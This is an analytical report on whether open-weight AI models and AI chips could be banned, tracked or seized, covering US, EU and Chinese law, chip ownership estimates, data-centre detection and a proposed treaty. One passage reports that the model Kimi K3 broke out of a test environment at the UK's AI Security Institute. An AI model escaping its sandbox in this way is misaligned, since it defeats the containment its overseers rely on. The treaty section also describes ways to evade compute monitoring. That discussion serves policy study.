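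Running the model then takes compatible software and, for K3, hardware far more powerful than a household computer. K3 uses two new methods, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, so programs written for older models can't run it without additional code. Moonshot published a technical report that could help skilled programmers rebuild lost software, but most users couldn't run the model until somebody did. Saving the programs and the chips' drivers along with the weights is much easier.

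Models could eventually disappear through neglect even if no one tries to suppress them. According to Hugging Face, interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release, and people engage with it for about six weeks on average. Storing the largest models also costs money. The volunteer who made *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of K3, asks for donations and says storage is the main bottleneck. At 2.5 bits per weight, K3 would still take up about 875 gigabytes.

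Suppose that 1,000 people hold a model and that each year half of the remaining holders delete it. After ten years, an average of about one copy would be left, with a 38% chance that none was. If ten libraries in different countries also archived the model, and each had an independent 50% chance of still having it after ten years, the chance of losing every copy would fall to about 0.04%.

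## Can the law ban open models or stop new ones?

A government can end most use of an open model without finding every copy, by regulating the companies that publish models, host them and build products on them. It can also ban developers from publishing new models, so that people have only the ones they already have.

### Four things a law could forbid

A law against open models could forbid releasing weights, hosting models for other people, using them in business, or possessing them privately.

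| What the law forbids | Who must obey | How the authorities could notice a breach | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing weights | Developers and download sites | A release is public, though an anonymous leak is hard to trace | Every copy people have already downloaded, and releases from abroad |
| Hosting models for others | Cloud companies and sellers of model access | Hosts advertise, and an investigator can open an account | Hosts abroad, and copies on users' own machines |
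| Using models in business | Every company and public body | Audits, contracts, staff who report their employer | Personal use, and secret use inside companies |
| Possessing models privately | Everyone with a computer | Searches of devices, network records, informers | Whatever the police miss |

A ban on releasing open models would be easier to enforce than a ban on possessing them, because it would apply to perhaps a few dozen developers, whose actions are easy to see. A possession ban would apply to everyone, and most breaches would happen out of sight.

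Business use falls in between. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a November 2026 report by the US House of Representatives that found Chinese open-weight models "widely used" across the American economy. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The House report warned that such figures could greatly understate actual use, because a company that runs a model on its own servers leaves no billing record.

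A product's name may also not reveal which model it is built on. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. People who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model with some government funding, found that it was built on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

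Even so, companies are much easier to regulate than individuals, since they keep records and have a lot to lose. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere gave the House investigators information about the models they use.

### Would a ban on companies be enough?

A government might therefore leave private copies alone and instead ban companies from hosting or using unapproved models. The argument is that most people would then lose access in practice, even if thousands of them still had the file on a drive.

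For the largest models, this is mostly right. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill eighteen H100s, which cost about $450,000 at early-2025 prices. Almost everyone who uses K3 must send requests to a host, and hosts have to be visible to find customers.

A law against open models could resemble the US law against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. That law threatened app stores and hosting companies with heavy fines unless the owner sold the app, but it did not punish users. TikTok went offline in the United States on 18 January 2025, hours before the law took effect, and came back the next day after Donald Trump, then president-elect, promised to delay enforcement. Unlike TikTok, though, a downloaded model can work without the company's servers.

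A ban on companies would affect smaller models much less. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes new laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory that can run models of roughly 120 billion weights. Customers could also rent a banned model from a host abroad if they could reach and pay the host.

Businesses could keep using AI by moving to approved models, but they would pay more and again depend on providers that can cut them off. The House report found that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. A consolidator could therefore reverse much of the broad access to AI by banning hosting and business use, without searching any homes.

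### What US law allows

The United States has issued export controls on model weights but has not put them into practice. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* describes an earlier draft, which set the threshold at models trained with 10^26 calculations. Officials feared that models of that size would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

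The rule exempted open-weight models, in keeping with US export law, which mostly does not restrict published information. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. The November 2026 regulation on rented chips formally rescinded the rule, which, according to the regulation, "has never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reports. The government still used its other export powers to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but both were hosted models.

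In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned imports of AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Critics feared that it could apply to a person who downloaded a Chinese model at home.

The government has been more cautious. In August 2026 Washington was considering limits on American companies' access to Chinese open models, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. By 15 October it had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts what US companies may supply to the organisations on it. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, instead describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American open models.

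### Are weights speech?

A US ban would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech from most government restriction. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

Those who think model weights are protected speech can point to *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers publish weights for a similar reason, to let others study and build on their work. But weights are closer to a machine that anyone can copy, because an algorithm sets them rather than a person, and nobody can read them the way programmers read source code.

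Even if weights are speech, the government could restrict them in some ways. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in 2025 on national-security grounds.

A ban on government purchases is probably the safest from legal challenge, since the government is choosing its own tools. A requirement to get permission before publishing is the most vulnerable, because US courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance. Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), holding that the censor had to decide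 quickly, go to court itself and prove its case there.

### The European Commission's power

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

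The power works best against a company with customers in Europe. A developer with no business there could ignore a request, and even one that complied couldn't delete weights that other people had already downloaded. The Act also exempts people who use AI purely for personal purposes from the duties it places on users. The Commission could therefore keep a model out of European products, but Article 93 gives it no power to punish someone for keeping a copy at home.

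### China's draft export controls

China has more influence over the supply of open models than either of them, because the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese developers. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export.

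For large models, the draft would require a licence to export weights, source code, design details and training methods if a model meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) checks them against existing models:

- **Training took at least 10^26 operations.** No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October. The largest had used roughly a fifth as much.
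- **The model has at least two trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights.** Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba.
- **The model ranks among the world's top ten.** Rankings of performance, amount of use, safety or training efficiency could all count, and the draft names no ranking body, so a weaker model might qualify through one narrow list.

Chinese developers are short of chips, so many build models that use only a small fraction of their weights for each request. These models take less computation to train than their size suggests, which is why the size test covers K3 and the training test does not. A developer could avoid the size test by stopping just below two trillion weights, but it would still have to stay out of the top ten.

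Under China's draft export controls, whether a licence is required would depend on how foreigners reach a model. People abroad could keep using a Chinese model through an API, website or app without a licence (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Installing the same model in a data centre abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft would therefore regulate only the kind of access that China couldn't later withdraw.

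It does not apply to weights already public. The Commerce Ministry has also promised automatic licences for open-source technology, which could make the controls a formality for open releases. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, found it unclear what that process would mean in practice and thought the new duties could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's note, advises companies not to treat these concessions as in force until the final list appears.

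A rule that took effect at once requires companies to register before they transfer any of the 40 technologies abroad through a sale, a licence or a change of owner. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The ministry learns from the registrations who is sending what abroad, but registering is not the same as getting permission.

The consultation ended on 15 November. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a note the law firm Akin posted on 20 November, still describes the additions as proposals and their scope as unsettled. Catherine Thorbecke seems right to argue, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is not stopping the outflow now but is making clear that it can.

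### Alibaba keeps its flagship closed

On 16 November, the day after the consultation closed, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which is over the draft's size limit. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that developers can buy access through Alibaba's API. Alibaba said it would soon make smaller versions available, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

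The timing is weak evidence that the draft was the cause. Alibaba had already offered some earlier Max models, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025, only as hosted services, and a company earns more from a model when nobody else can host it. Security worries may also have played a part. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking abilities of their recent models since the government proposed banning exports of such technology.

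Whatever the reason, Alibaba ended open access to its best model by not uploading a file, and users abroad have no old copy of Qwen4-Max.

### Why new supply could stop

Anyone can copy an open model, but few organisations can afford to train a leading one, and fewer still are willing to give it away. Homeland Security News Wire names five Chinese companies that release capable open models every few months: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax and Moonshot. The Chinese government has authority over all five. American open releases are voluntary one-offs, as the Manhattan Institute points out, so users can't count on more of them.

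Beijing has already discussed using that authority. According to the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank (CNAS, 2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options reportedly went as far as barring public release.

The United States can slow the same companies without banning any model. Its November rule limits the chips they can rent abroad, and some data centres must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year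 if it lost all its overseas computing power.

US developers are also trying to stop distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that stopping it would affect smaller updates first, while the limits on rented chips would affect the long training runs behind new flagship models. Chinese chips may fill some of the gap. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said Zhipu and DeepSeek were working with Huawei on its processors, and that 2027 would be critical for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

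Beijing has reasons to keep open-model releases going. The Jamestown Foundation describes Beijing's support for open weights as a hedge against US limits on computing power. If Chinese releases did stop, others could replace part of the supply. Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition in March 2026 with Mistral AI of France, Sarvam of India and others to build open models. But Nvidia is subject to US law, so this supply would depend partly on US government decisions.

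### Should governments restrict open models?

The strongest reason to restrict a release is that nobody can undo it. Hackers have used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to research by the security company CrowdStrike cited by Ding and Anderson. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to break into other companies' websites. But a US and UK government analysis rated the hacking abilities of the best Chinese models as significantly behind those of the best American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Existing models already pose a danger, but future ones will probably pose a greater one.

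That favours the proposal by Özcan and colleagues to judge models one at a time and make release depend on a rigorous assessment of the risks. Anthropic, which sells hosted models that compete with open ones, says that it has never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

Opponents of restriction worry more about who would control AI afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* grants that open weights help criminals, but calls them the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that a government favouring one kind of AI over another is a greater risk. Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) adds that open-source software now supports most of the internet.

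Countries that build on open models also have a stake in whether new ones are released. CNAS's October article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the Chinese draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long-standing support for open weights, and links this to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Its developers could keep the version they have, but without new open releases they would need another base model or a much larger budget to keep up.

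The two sides disagree mainly about what a licensing office would do with its power, and less about individual dangerous models. A rule that blocks models that can help someone make a bioweapon leaves most models alone. China's top-ten test covers whichever models are best at the time, whether or not they are dangerous, so it would keep applying as AI improves. A consolidator that refused licences under such a test could keep everyone else behind the frontier indefinitely without banning any existing model.

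## How much AI computing power could be physically seized?

Anyone with a copy of an open model still needs chips to run it. Chips are harder to hide than files and can't be copied as files can. Most powerful chips are in large data centres owned by a few companies, so an actor with police or soldiers would have to enter far fewer buildings to seize them than to find copies of a model.

### Who owns the chips

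Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the five largest US hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Hyperscalers are companies that run online services from very large data centres. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that was in TPUs, AI chips that Google designs.

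Epoch measures other chips in H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit calculations they can do per second. Google's seventh-generation TPU does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure is rough because a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and the job it is doing.

Companies don't publish lists of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each one has mostly from sales. Nvidia says that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. Epoch divides that revenue among them using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. It also adjusts for discounts. For example, if the customers who buy half the chips pay 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 95% of the full price, and those customers get about 5.6% more chips per dollar than average.

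CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. Epoch uses this ratio to estimate the company's later purchases from the power capacity it reports.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the number sold by the end of 2025. Because companies take weeks or months to install chips, probably only 12 to 16 million were running by then. The table applies Epoch's estimates to the 20 million.

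| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| Chinese companies, through official sales | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Buyers of chips smuggled into China | 0.3 to 1.6 million | 2% to 8% |
| Everyone else | 1.8 to 3.1 million | 9% to 15% |

If a government seized all the AI chips owned by the five hyperscalers, 29% of AI computing power would remain, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the remainder could in principle supply three developers of that size. In practice, its owners would struggle to combine it because they include dozens of small cloud companies, firms such as Tesla, and state-backed projects in several countries.

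The US government would have little reason to stop at five companies. CoreWeave and xAI are American too, and taking their chips as well would leave about 22%. If China's government also took the chips its own companies hold, including smuggled ones, the rest of the world would have between 9% and 15%, and some of that would still be in the United States.

Seizing the hyperscalers' chips would also stop OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all the computing power they use. Taking over the leading AI developers would capture much less computing power. Epoch estimates that the five developers with the most, including the AI divisions of Google and Meta, together used less than half of the world's running chips.

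Epoch's figures leave out home computers and chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold, and they count jointly owned data centres under one company. They are also a year old. Epoch expected the world total to roughly triple during 2026, so even if the hyperscalers' share hasn't changed, the other 29% now amounts to much more computing power. Their share may have fallen, since Nvidia's other customers drove the company's growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

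### Why a large site can't hide

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the power capacity of the site's computing equipment at about 946 megawatts, second to an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. By the end of the month Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts, which made Colossus 2 the largest known site. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

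A site that size needs heavy power lines and substations or its own power plant. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the building needs large cooling equipment, usually outdoors. Epoch finds sites through news reports, company announcements, building permits and satellite images. When it knows which chips a site has, it multiplies their number by the power each server draws. Otherwise it estimates the power from the cooling equipment it can see. About 80% of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so a site listed at 946 megawatts could plausibly use between about 680 and 1,320.

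These methods also work in countries that publish little. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged that a building at Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia was running, partly because satellite images showed coloured blurs around the moving fans on its cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. A state's intelligence service can probably do better than a research institute working from commercial images.

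Hiding the power supply would be difficult too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to limit AI development and discusses how governments would find the chips. According to the paper, an owner could bury the power lines, but the digging would take a long time and be visible to satellites. Aluminium smelters use comparable amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit them to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre.

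Smaller sites are much harder to spot. The 86 sites Epoch AI tracks covered about 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to a September update on its *AI data centers* page. Sites under 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 15 megawatts at CoreWeave's ratio. By the same ratio, a cluster of 16 H100s needs about 24 kilowatts, roughly as much as 19 average American homes, and could fit in the back room of an office.

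### Whose police can enter?

Police can normally enter buildings only in their own country. Epoch AI does not track where each owner's chips are, but the five largest sites it has measured are all in the United States, in Tennessee, Texas, Indiana, Ohio and Georgia. Together they hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, which US authorities could reach without crossing a border.

The split between countries is less certain than the split between companies. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch estimate that the United States has about 70% of global AI computing power and China about 15%. Chinese companies' official purchases account for only a third of China's share, though smuggled chips could make up much of the rest.

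US companies also own data centres abroad, and governments elsewhere are promoting their own. Nvidia calls this business "sovereign AI" and says it made up 15% of the company's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK.

If the US government tried to seize the chips in a data centre that Microsoft runs in France, French police could stop anyone from removing them. Washington could still order Microsoft to shut the site down, and Microsoft could probably do much of that remotely. France could take the building, but it might not be able to run the machines without Microsoft's passwords and engineers. Either government could stop the other from using the site more easily than it could use the site itself.

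A data center's owner can also shut out a tenant without police. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor SpaceXAI. Anthropic's protection against being shut out is a contract that a court would have to enforce.

### What the law allows

Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could gather chips in the United States under the Fifth Amendment, which lets it take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. They price 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and at that rate the five hyperscalers' chips would cost around $440 billion. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the actual cost might be lower, but the government would also have to pay for any buildings and power equipment it took.

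A president who wanted to move faster might claim emergency powers. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he lacked the authority because Congress had not granted it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a less drastic method, letting presidents allocate scarce facilities and make companies fill government orders first, although Congress has to renew most of it periodically. A government could use such a power to claim a cloud company's computing capacity without taking its buildings.

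China's government has a firmer legal basis. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property for defence.

The steel case is only partly reassuring. The companies got their mills back because Truman obeyed the court. The court took almost two months to rule, and a government that held a data centre for that long could copy the models stored there.

### Keeping a seized data centre running

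An actor that only wants to stop other people from using AI can post guards and switch off the machines. Using the chips is harder because a data centre needs technicians to replace failed parts, engineers to manage the cooling, and administrators with the passwords to the software that assigns work to thousands of chips. If customers have encrypted their files, the actor also needs their keys to get the models.

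Google's TPUs would probably be the hardest to use without the owner's help, because Google designs the chips and much of their software. Epoch estimates that they amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, nearly a fifth of the world total.

A government would therefore want the existing staff to stay. In 1952 the commerce secretary told the steel companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the United States. Engineers at a cloud company might also keep working if refusing meant losing their jobs or going to prison. Anthropic's quick compliance with the June order suggests that a government would often get what it wanted by writing to the owner, and would need to send police only if the owner refused.

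Seized chips could be put to use sooner where they are than if they were moved. In early 2025 CoreWeave needed about three months from buying new chips to having paying customers use them. It later did this within weeks, but only where a building with enough power was ready. A government that removed the chips from hundreds of small data centres would first have to find or build space with enough power to run them.

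### Cutting the power or destroying the site

A grid operator can disconnect a data centre without entering it and reconnect it later. Backup generators would keep the site running only while they had fuel. Disconnecting data centres may become harder as owners build their own power plants. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 announced projects that would each need over 100 megawatts. The developers of the largest, AI campuses of several gigawatts, intend to run their own off-grid power supplies. To cut power to one of these campuses, a government would have to stop its fuel supply or take over its power plant.

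Destruction is mainly an option against sites in other countries. Scher and colleagues include military strikes in their proposed treaty as a last resort, and cite attacks on weapons programmes as precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. One target, Fordow, was inside a mountain. A data centre would be easier to hit because it has to release its heat outdoors.

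Scher and colleagues say that data centres could probably be shut down without much collateral damage. That seems more plausible for people nearby than for customers, since a cloud company's data centres may also serve hospitals, banks and government offices. A strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war that harmed the attacker far more than destroying the chips helped it, so the threat of a strike is most credible against weaker states.

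Bombed chips are also useless to the attacker. A consolidator trying to widen its own lead would rather capture a million chips than destroy them, but it might bomb them if it could not hold the territory or feared that a rival was about to catch up.

### A treaty to gather the chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft treaty is the most detailed public plan for bringing the world's chips under control. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs, but people could keep using existing models.

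Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored site. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or working together on the same job. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the limit should exclude most household and personal use. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely.

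The limit also has to make illegal training impractically slow. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision calculations per second. Sixteen of them running at half speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 calculations, the level at which the treaty requires supervision, and two years to reach 10^24, above which training would be illegal. The table gives the same calculation for other cluster sizes and the authors' expectations for finding such clusters.

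| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 calculations | How hard to find | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Outside the treaty's limit | Never |

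The treaty would require countries to register every covered cluster within 120 days, but under the timetable in the table, the smallest ones would take until the second year. The plan is to start with satellite images and power data for the largest sites. For small clusters, it would rely more on sales records, inspections, undercover purchases, payments to owners who come forward, and informers.

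Some chips and models would likely escape the treaty's controls. According to the paper, smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, and a government might hide its own chips. The paper also treats it as infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so the treaty would instead prohibit large-scale further training of those models. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. If research continued at that pace, the size of cluster that governments had to monitor would shrink just as quickly.

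MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added another rule in April 2026. Someone could spread thousands of chips over many small sites, train a model over the internet, and deny that the sites were connected if inspectors found one. The revised limit also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Using a simulation that extrapolates from smaller experiments, MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. An evader would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of places, and one of them might reveal the operation.

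These safeguards do much less against people who only want to run a model. Each hidden site could run its own copy without sending data to the others, so it would not create the traffic between sites that might expose a training project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling inference would take more invasive measures than their treaty contains.

They also acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but they consider the present race more dangerous because as few as one to ten people might control the first superhuman AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China could each veto major decisions, making it harder for either to turn the system against the rest. But each government would still control the chips on its own soil and have a list of their locations and serial numbers. If it later abandoned the treaty,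 it could use that list to seize them much faster than it could today.

Even then, the 16-H100 limit would let people run capable models outside the monitored sites, including Llama 3.1 405B, which needs only twelve H100s. Kimi K3 would be too large at four bits per weight, but the volunteer-made version at 2.5 bits would fit within the limit. According to the paper, the limit might have to fall to eight H100s, and even those could run a compressed copy of the Llama model.

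## What can scattered consumer machines still run?

If a government emptied every data centre, people would still have their gaming computers, laptops and phones. Collecting those would mean entering hundreds of millions of homes, and even MIRI's draft treaty leaves most of these devices alone. How useful they would be for running AI depends first on how much memory each one has.

### Memory comes before speed

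A language model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read weights from memory for each token. A slow chip with enough memory gives the same answers as a fast one, only later. A machine with too little memory either can't load the model or has to keep fetching parts of it from disk.

At four bits, each weight takes half a byte, so a model with 30 billion weights takes 15 gigabytes. That fits on a single 32-gigabyte gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, and leaves 17 gigabytes for working memory, which grows with the length of the text. Kimi K3 takes 1,400 gigabytes at four bits, so its weights alone would need 44 of these cards.

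| Model | Total weights | Size at four bits | 32 GB cards needed | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | 27 billion |
| Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 199 GB | 7 | 17 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 203 GB | 7 | 405 billion |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 12 | 40 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 | a small fraction |

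The last column varies so much because some of these are mixture-of-experts models. Much of their network consists of many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Llama 3.1 405B isn't built this way, so it uses every weight for every token.

A machine that can read 400 gigabytes a second from its memory would need about half a second per token to read all of Llama 3.1 405B. For the Qwen model with 397 billion weights, it would have to read only 8.5 gigabytes per token, so it could in theory produce 47 tokens a second. But the Qwen model still needs about 200 gigabytes of memory, as Llama does, because the next token may go to any of its experts.

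An owner willing to wait could leave most of a model's weights on a disk. GLM 5.2 would need 20 gigabytes from the disk for each token, which would take four seconds at five gigabytes a second. At that speed, a one-page answer would take about 40 minutes.

### What people own

The machines in most homes are much weaker than an RTX 5090. Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, surveys its users' hardware every month. In July 2026, 25.9% had a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory and 5.43% had one with 24 gigabytes, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026), while almost half had less than 10. The RTX 5090 was in only 0.41% of surveyed machines in April, according to The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026).

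A 30-billion-weight model would almost fill a 16-gigabyte graphics card before processing any text. According to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular graphics* (2026), 36% of surveyed Steam users had cards with 16 gigabytes or more, and about 10% had more than 16. Only that 10% could run such a model comfortably on their graphics card, and people who play computer games probably have better cards than most households. An eight-billion-weight model takes four gigabytes and would run on most of the other users' cards.

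Some computers avoid the limit by letting the graphics processor use the machine's main memory. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) describes using a Mac with 36 gigabytes of memory to scan a whole French book and translate it into English. It took five hours, and DeLong had not yet checked the quality. NVIDIA (2026) announced laptops and small desktops for autumn 2026 that it says can run models with 120 billion weights.

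### How far behind is one gaming card?

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared scores on four measures: GPQA-Diamond, which has very hard science questions; MMLU-Pro, which covers many school and university subjects; the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests; and LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers.

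In Epoch's data, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond and 84% on MMLU-Pro. Seven months later, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model from the South Korean company LG, nearly matched those scores with 74% and 82%.

A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 with only eight billion weights scored 74% on MMLU-Pro, the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o from a year earlier. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 61% to GPT-4o's 49%.

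Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. A small model also has less room to store facts. The 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.6 beats the much larger Qwen 3.5 on some coding tests but loses to it on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

As of late November 2026, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, included no update to the consumer-hardware finding. The lag may have grown, because the best open models now need far more than one card. Ahmad Osman (2026), the founder of a local-AI company, predicted in his talk *The Desktop Frontier* that a 32-gigabyte card would match GLM 5.2 in about 18 months, by late 2027. He called that conservative, but he has a commercial reason to be optimistic about home hardware, and 18 months is already longer than Epoch's range for the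 lag.

The prediction is based on research covering 51 open models, which found that the number of weights needed for a given ability halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, going from GLM 5.2's 744 billion weights to 50 billion, which would fit on the card, would take almost four halvings, or a little under 14 months. But each halving comes from a newly trained model, so a gaming card gets more useful with age only while its owner can keep downloading better models. The developers who train those models use large clusters.

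### How much computing power do homes hold?

Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its count of Nvidia's AI chips, and nobody seems to have made a careful estimate of the computing power it leaves out. DeLong's guess that all the world's computers can do about 10^22 eight-bit calculations per second is too low, because Epoch's 20 million H100-equivalents alone, at about 2 × 10^15 each, can do four times as many.

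Gaming cards are the easiest part to estimate. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Discrete GPU Market Share Swells To 94%, AMD Drops To 6%* (2025) gives a forecast of 163 million separate graphics cards in use by 2028. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. If the average card is between a tenth and a quarter as fast as a high-end one, which is only an assumption, all 163 million would equal roughly 5 to 13 million H100s. That is substantial next to the 20 million in Epoch's count.

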